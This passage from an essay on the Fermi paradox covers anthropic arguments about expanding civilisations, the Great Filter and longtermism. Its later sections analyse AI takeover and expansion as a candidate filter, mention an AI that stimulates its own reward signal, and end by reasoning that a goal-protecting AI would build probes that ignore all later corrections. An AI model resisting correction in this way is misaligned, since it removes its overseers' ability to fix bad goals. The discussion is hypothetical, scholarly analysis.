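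Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, dealt with this by modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to real measurements and checking whether they could recover it. They could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars, but in dustier spirals a swarm had to capture about 20 per cent to be detected. None of their 129 galaxies showed evidence of a swarm. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies host swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. The 3/N rule gives nearly the same limit, 3/129 or 2.3 per cent.

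That bound is about 20,000 times weaker than the one from arrivals, but it doesn't depend on anyone having travelled here. Curtis and colleagues also describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found nothing. The search could detect only galaxies completely enclosed by a very cold screen.

None of these searches could find the quiet expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, in which probes draw on perhaps a dozen stars per galaxy. A dozen stars is about a billionth of the minimum that the 2026 method can detect in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way.

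### Models of a universe filling up

The bound above treats the Milky Way as a target and asks who could have hit it. Later models follow the whole universe as expanding civilisations fill it. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, adapted the mathematics of bubbles that form and grow when a substance changes phase. The share of space still empty at time t is

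g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

where f(t′) is the rate at which expanders appear per unit of comoving volume and V(t′, t) is the volume that one starting at t′ has filled by t. This is exp(−Nq) again, with the rate and the territory changing over time.

Olson assumes that expanders appear at random, spread in every direction at a steady speed and, after a delay, visibly change the matter they reach. In his default scenario, they travel at half the speed of light and the delay is 100 million years. One expander appears per billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light years on a side. At Armstrong and Sandberg's density, that cube would hold about 38 million bright galaxies. Even at this rate, expanders would fill 88 per cent of the universe today. Olson chose such low rates because higher ones would make an empty neighbourhood like ours extremely unlikely.

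In a faster scenario, with expansion at 94 per cent of light speed and a delay of 800 million years, the universe is 98.8 per cent full, but observers in only 2.5 per cent of the remaining empty space could see any sign of the expansion. Light from a fast frontier arrives only shortly before the frontier itself, so it has reached few of the regions that are still empty.

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, applied this to infrared searches. He assumed that a sizeable share of galaxy-spanning civilisations would keep expanding, and tested 81 scenarios in which humanity arrived at an average time or somewhat late. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible one is at least 250 million light years away. If expanders move at 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number in view is below one at any distance. On these assumptions, finding nothing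 in nearby galaxies is unsurprising.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, began with the different puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Many stars will last hundreds or thousands of times longer than the Sun, and they think evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ, which strongly favours late arrivals on long-lived planets. Their middle estimate for n is 6.

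Hanson and colleagues propose that species like ours face a deadline. Loud civilisations expand fast, change the look of their territory and prevent species like ours from arising there, so such species must arise before the expanders arrive. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as typical of when loud civilisations start, which implies that expansion is recent and continuing. They estimate that expanders now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. Since we see none, they infer that the frontiers move at more than half the speed of light. Quiet civilisations would have to outnumber loud ones by over 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in the Milky Way.

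Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may have appeared late because Earth took billions of years to develop the conditions it needs, and events that seem to have happened only once may have done so for reasons other than improbability. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, the timing of humanity's appearance is less puzzling and Hanson's deadline loses much of its support. But the silence becomes harder to explain, because improbable evolution could no longer account for a tiny q.

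Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, removed the hard steps and the visible changes, leaving three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches an expansion, the speed u of the frontier, and the earliest date at which launches can begin. The share of galaxies filled by now is

f = 1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave)

X_self is the expected number of launches from a given galaxy, and X_wave is the expected number of launches elsewhere whose frontiers would have reached that galaxy. A frontier, unlike a coasting probe, keeps its speed relative to the galaxies around it.

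Half the universe would be full today if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched an expansion, assuming that launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that frontiers move at a tenth of light speed. If launches could begin only after 7.3 billion years, the figure would be one in 240,000. With the earlier start and frontiers moving close to light speed, it would be one in a billion. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe instead of half. In this model, therefore, only a narrow range of launch rates separates a nearly empty universe from a nearly full one.

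### Observers in empty places

If expansion makes a region unsuitable for observers like us, all such observers must live where no expansion has arrived. The conclusions we can draw from our empty surroundings then depend on how we reason from the fact that we exist, and Kipping compares two rules for this reasoning.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though we were a random member of a chosen group of observers who actually exist. If the group contains only observers in unfilled regions, all of them see silence. As long as some of these observers remain, the silence is equally likely whether the universe is nearly empty or nearly full, so the bound on q disappears. This result depends on excluding the expanders from the group. If they count as observers, we would be very unusual in a nearly full universe, and our position would again be evidence against such a universe.

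The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping supposes that species like ours arise in proportion to λ, so the number of observers in unfilled regions is proportional to λ exp(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and start date. This number is largest when kλ is 1, which means the universe is about 63 per cent full. Applying the same weighting to the simple bound restores the original limit: someone who starts with no idea of q's order of magnitude would put 95 per cent of the probability below 3/N. The weighting also makes values of q far below 1/N less probable, because they imply few observers.

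The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that launches are proportional to observers. If species like ours are common but almost never expand, we can infer little about the number of launches from the number of observers. The strength of the bound depends partly on which assumption about how to reason is right, and philosophers have not settled that.

### Is the silence surprising?

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known values. Its toy example multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, one star in a billion produces a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random, the galaxy is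 empty 21 per cent of the time, because several low values sometimes occur together.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published estimates for the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Random combinations of these estimates gave an average of 53 million civilisations, but also a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance (confidence interval 0.2 to 20 per cent) that we are alone in the observable universe. They also considered the origin of life directly, and judged that its probability on a suitable planet is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

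Sandberg is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible. The 2013 paper shows how small q must be for the silence to be likely, while the 2018 paper argues that we never had good reason to think q was larger. Going from one galaxy to 2.57 million lowers the required q by 6.4 orders of magnitude. If our uncertainty were spread evenly over 200 orders of magnitude, this would rule out only about 3 per cent of that range. The extra galaxies matter more if the range is narrower, as in the published estimates, where going from the Milky Way to the observable universe cuts the chance of being alone by two thirds.

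The 2013 paper makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve mainly for people who are confident that expanding civilisations are not extremely rare. Someone who believes that one galaxy in a thousand produces an expansion could once have explained the silence by saying that ours happened not to, but now has to explain why none of the thousands of expansions that began in other galaxies reached us.

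## What follows for human extinction and expansionist AI

If expansion is as rare as the silence suggests, at least one step on the way to it is very hard to pass. Whether humanity has already passed it depends on how q, the chance that a galaxy produces an expansion, breaks down:

q = a × p

Here a is the average number of civilisations at humanity's stage per galaxy, and p is the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand. The filter is early if a is tiny and late if p is tiny. The silence limits only their product, q. For example, q is one in a billion if a is one in a billion and every such civilisation expands, or if a is one in a million and only one in a thousand expands. We would see the same sky in both cases, but humanity's prospects are excellent in the first and dismal in the second.

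### Is a bigger territory good news?

Armstrong and Sandberg think their result makes late extinction less likely. Extinction would have to strike almost every civilisation before its first launch to explain why we see no alien civilisations. They grant that AI, self-replication and relativistic projectiles may be inherently risky. But a civilisation could settle its own solar system first, which would make it harder to destroy, and master the risky technologies afterwards. It could finish its launches within a few decades of gaining those technologies. Even if such paths are rare, there are many chances across millions of galaxies for some civilisation to take one.

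This weakens extinction as a complete explanation of the silence, but it doesn't imply that humanity is safer. Having more galaxies in range lowers the upper limit on q, and either a or p could be small enough to meet that limit. If one galaxy in a thousand produced a civilisation like ours, and 2.57 million galaxies were in range, p would have to be below about one in 860. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Katja Grace therefore treats a large total filter as evidence for larger filters in both the past and the future.

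How much the silence should change our estimate of p depends on how uncertain we are about a. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over 200 orders of magnitude, up to a maximum of one civilisation per galaxy, silence is only about 1.5 per cent more likely when p is one in a thousand than when p is one, because nearly every value of a is small enough to explain the silence by itself. If the uncertainty covers only ten orders of magnitude, up to the same maximum, silence is nearly twice as likely with the smaller p. Both the good news and the bad news are therefore weak unless we already know a good deal about how often civilisations arise.

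### The self-indication argument for a late filter

The self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers in our position, changes this. Grace (2010) used it in *SIA doomsday* to argue that most of the filter lies ahead. Hanson retells the argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonisation in the third. The first two worlds each have one planet at our stage, while the third has three. If the worlds start out equally probable, weighting them by observers raises the third world's probability from one in three to three in five. Hanson wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk as a result.

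With 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about a, the same weighting increases the smaller p's advantage from 1.5 per cent to a factor of a thousand. If only one civilisation in a thousand expands, the universe can hold a thousand times as many civilisations like ours without filling up.

Armstrong first accepted Grace's argument, but in *SIA won't doom you* he objected that it depends on the choice of prior probabilities. He imagined four equally likely worlds, two with early filters and two with late ones. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. Self-indication raises the probability of each populous world to one in three and lowers that of each of the others to one in six, so the total probability of a late filter stays at one half. A commenter replied that Armstrong got this result by giving the early-filter worlds more planets to start with.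 For any fixed number of planets, a later filter leaves more civilisations at our stage.

The commenter is right about that, since nothing suggests that universes with early filters are larger. But Armstrong is right that the size of the effect depends on the prior. He expected self-indication to increase the chance of doom only slightly. That holds if we already know roughly how common civilisations are, but not if our uncertainty covers hundreds of orders of magnitude.

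Rejecting self-indication may not remove the problem. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace argues that the main rival to self-indication, the self-sampling assumption, also favours larger future filters. If our reference class includes people who have survived the coming dangers, we are more typical of that class when few such people ever exist. This argument applies only to filters between stages that the class includes, so it is less general than the argument from self-indication.

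### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, put the self-indication argument into Olson's model of a universe filling up. Kipping's model ties the number of observers like us to the number of expansions, but Olson and Ord treat the two separately. Civilisations at our stage appear at a rate γ per unit of volume and time, and a fraction p of them expand at speed v. (They call this fraction q.) The share of space still empty today is

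g = exp(−γpv³K)

where K, about 1,268 in their units, reflects the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. The number of observers who find themselves in empty space today is proportional to γg.

Olson and Ord assume that γ is equally likely to have any order of magnitude within a very wide range. When they weight each possibility by its number of observers and sum over γ, the result is proportional to 1/(pv³). Self-indication therefore changes prior estimates of p and v as follows, apart from rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

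P(p) → P(p)/p

P(v) → P(v)/v³

The effect on estimates of speed is very large. Someone evenly split between a maximum speed of 10 per cent and 90 per cent of light speed should become 99.9 per cent confident in the lower one. The effect on estimates of survival is smaller but still large. An even split between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of expanding becomes nine to one in favour of the lower chance.

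A search of the sky can undo the first change, the one to the estimate of v. Slow expansion is correlated with a high rate of civilisations, many of which should be visible. If a survey was certain to detect every expanding civilisation whose light has reached us and found none, the estimate of v would return to its original value. If the survey had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting each one, the person in the example would still be 63 per cent confident in the lower speed. Finding nothing does not change the estimate of p. Only humanity's own successful expansion would change it, and by then the information would be too late to help.

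Olson and Ord argue that the low p may reflect civilisations dying out as well as choosing to stay at home. They split p into independent steps, such as surviving until the technology exists and then deciding to use it. Self-indication divides the prior for each step by that step's probability, so it makes survival look less likely as well as expansion. The argument applies only to dangers that every civilisation has to face.

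The strength of their conclusion depends on one's initial doubts. For someone who is certain that p is at least one half, self-indication can shift the odds between any two values of p by at most a factor of two, but someone who gives real weight to values near one in a million ends up almost certain of doom.

Olson and Ord propose using projects such as Breakthrough Starshot as a test. Self-indication predicts that such projects will meet frustrating difficulties, because the highest practical speed is probably low. If fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, the prediction about speed fails, and the prediction about extinction becomes less credible. But a project can also fail for lack of money, and a gram-scale craft that reaches a nearby star would reveal little about the top speed of a probe that has to survive for billions of years and then stop.

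### Can AI be the Great Filter?

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that AI could be the late filter, if superintelligent systems appear before civilisations have settled more than one planet. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes such a filter, which stops a technical civilisation within a few centuries of emerging.

The standard objection is that an AI able to replace its makers could also expand in their place. Hanson noted that an unfriendly superintelligence should be visible, and Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, developed the point. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) applies similar reasoning to replicators: any filter that comes after their invention is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox. The objection has three premises:

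1. The AI outlasts its makers and can maintain its own industry.
2. It has goals that more resources or greater security would serve, so it expands.
3. We would notice the expansion, because we could see it or because it would have reached us.

If all three hold, an AI takeover counts as passing the filter, and the silence is evidence that such takeovers are rare.

The first premise fails if the AI stalls. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that falling birth rates end civilisations, and that their machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. Consciousness seems irrelevant, since a replicator needs only automation. But an AI could help to destroy its makers, for example in a war, before any machines can mine, repair and build without them. That would be a late filter, though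 like any late filter it would have to work almost every time.

The second premise fails if the AI has no use for the rest of the universe. Commenters on the forum version of Lewis's post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, give the example of a system that only stimulates its own reward signal. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI might stop expansion without destroying anyone, because its rational advice would discourage civilisations from projects they pursue for prestige or romance.

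Sergey Ivliev replies to Popov in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that what is rational depends on one's goals. He argues that backups in other star systems are worthwhile whenever

PV > C

where P is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and C is the cost of the backups. By his estimate, a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed needs only 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, so C is tiny. Even a system that cares only about its reward signal might want to protect that signal for as long as possible. The inequality gives no reason to expand, though, to an AI that puts no value on its future. If every civilisation trained its AI in much the same way, many of these systems could share that indifference, and Hart's reply that one exception is enough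 would lose some of its force.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because an AI could expand unseen. Ivliev expects successful expansion to use small probes that hibernate for long periods and copy themselves only within set limits. He places the filter before what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, the stage when a civilisation's AI can maintain and extend industry beyond its home planet. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this stage. He argues that some civilisations past it would certainly send probes, and that the absence of artefacts in the Solar System suggests that no such civilisations arose within reach.

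But the quieter the expansion, the less we can infer from the absence of artefacts. Ivliev himself says that searches for them are underdeveloped, so his evidence for placing the filter so early is weak. Quiet AIs could be common, but our survival is evidence against hostile ones. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes sent to wipe out young civilisations would take so few resources that they could be put everywhere.

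Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggest that an AI could also go unseen by expanding so fast that its light barely outruns its probes. Others reply that this doesn't explain why the probes haven't already arrived, given how many older planets there are. If such expansions were common, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the universe's history than we do.

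AI is therefore a poor candidate for the Great Filter unless it usually stalls, stays at home or hides. That doesn't mean AI is safe. Lewis gives the example of a universe in which a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and advanced AI then ends nine in ten civilisations. Almost all of the filter in this universe comes before intelligent life appears.

We cannot detect that danger from the silence, because p includes expansion by AIs as well as by their makers. The silence limits p without showing how much of it comes from AIs. Self-indication lowers the probability of an AI takeover followed by expansion, as Grace argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, but it lowers the probability of a good expansion just as much. It raises the probability that nobody expands, perhaps because everyone has died.

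Evidence for a late filter is therefore evidence against expansionist AI, and vice versa. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2019) argues that if humanity faces at most one of the two dangers, convincing evidence for both may justify more optimism than convincing evidence for only one. This could happen, for example, if the conflict revealed a fault in how we judge such evidence.

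### What extinction would lose

Human extinction would also be a greater loss if intergalactic expansion is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg argue, because humanity could miss the chance to settle billions of galaxies rather than just the Milky Way. They conclude that if we are alone, we may have a much stronger duty to protect the future than most people recognise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the underlying argument in 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*. Every year of delay in settling space wastes starlight that could support an immense number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small fraction of this potential, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom argued that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

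Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimated that probes could reach 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent. Both figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's counts if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars. According to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), even a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by one light year each year, which reduces the volume within reach by about one part in 5.5 billion annually. Waiting a thousand years to launch more safely would put less than a millionth of that volume out of reach.

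These totals hold only if nobody else would use the galaxies. In Hanson's model, where other civilisations are already expanding, human extinction would leave much of the territory to them, and whether that is a loss depends on what they value. Self-indication also reduces the expected volume within reach, because it favours low speeds. The reduction is a factor of about 180 for the person who considers 10 per cent and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely.

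The philosopher Christian Tarsney questions whether we can predict our effects on such a distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he supposes that later events could cancel whatever difference we make now. If these events occur at a constant rate r, and the value of a settled region grows with its volume, the expected value of preventing extinction is proportional to

∫ t³ exp(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

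Halving r makes the result 16 times larger, so a small chance that r is extremely low can dominate the calculation. Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomically good outcomes. One reply is that the probabilities need not be tiny for humanity as a whole, even if one person's contribution is. This reply supports the case for action by a government more than by an individual donor.

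David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* raises a different objection, that surviving the present century is worth less the more dangerous the future is. If every century has value v and extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv, whatever r is, so eliminating it entirely adds only v, the value of one century.

Expansion raises the value of reducing extinction risk, but by less than one might expect from the number of galaxies. If the value of the *n*th century is n³ times today's, as it might be for settlers filling a growing sphere, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 600 times the present century's value if each later century carries a 20 per cent risk, and about six million times if each carries a 1 per cent risk. The value is therefore astronomical only if the risk falls and stays low. A *Summary*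 of Thorstad's paper calls the necessary assumption a "time of perils", in which fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk are followed by a risk below 1 per cent per century. Thorstad considers three arguments for this assumption and finds none convincing.

Armstrong and Sandberg's work suggests that intergalactic expansion could partly protect a civilisation from extinction. Once galaxies have moved beyond each other's reach, war or infection in one cannot spread to the others, so a civilisation living in many of them could survive almost any local disaster. But this protects nobody until the first probes have arrived, millions of years from now, and it doesn't protect against a flaw that every probe carries.

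### Whose values would spread

A future on this scale could be good or bad, depending on what the probes are built to do. But if colonies compete as Hanson supposed in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the founders' wishes hardly matter, because colonists selected for speed end up controlling the frontier.

That selection needs many generations. A frontier that crossed 65,000 light years in hops of 20 light years would go through 3,250 generations. If each new colony had a one in a thousand chance of abandoning the founder's aims, only 4 per cent of the lines of descent would still keep those aims by the end. More than 99 per cent would keep them if expansion took only the two or three stages that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, with each stage launching many probes. They therefore expect the project to be easier to control from the centre.

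Even with few generations, values may not last, because a colony could change its aims over billions of years in one place. A rival could also overtake the first sender. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a probe at half the speed of light takes two billion years to travel a billion light years. A rival with probes at 99 per cent of light speed could launch 980 million years later and still arrive first. The first sender's aims would be secure only if its probes travelled close to the highest practical speed or could defend what they had taken.

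If the sender were an AI, its values could last even longer. A human civilisation would have to agree on its instructions and stop factions from sending their own, whereas an AI could send exact copies of its goals and use error correction to preserve them. If those goals were bad, the probes would carry them unchanged to every galaxy they reached.

There would be little time to correct a mistake after launch. A radio signal sent one year after launch would take four years to catch a probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed, and 99 years to catch one travelling at 99 per cent. The probe would also have to accept the correction, and a rival could take over a probe that accepts new instructions. An AI determined to protect its goals would therefore have good reason to build probes that ignore all later messages, including its own.
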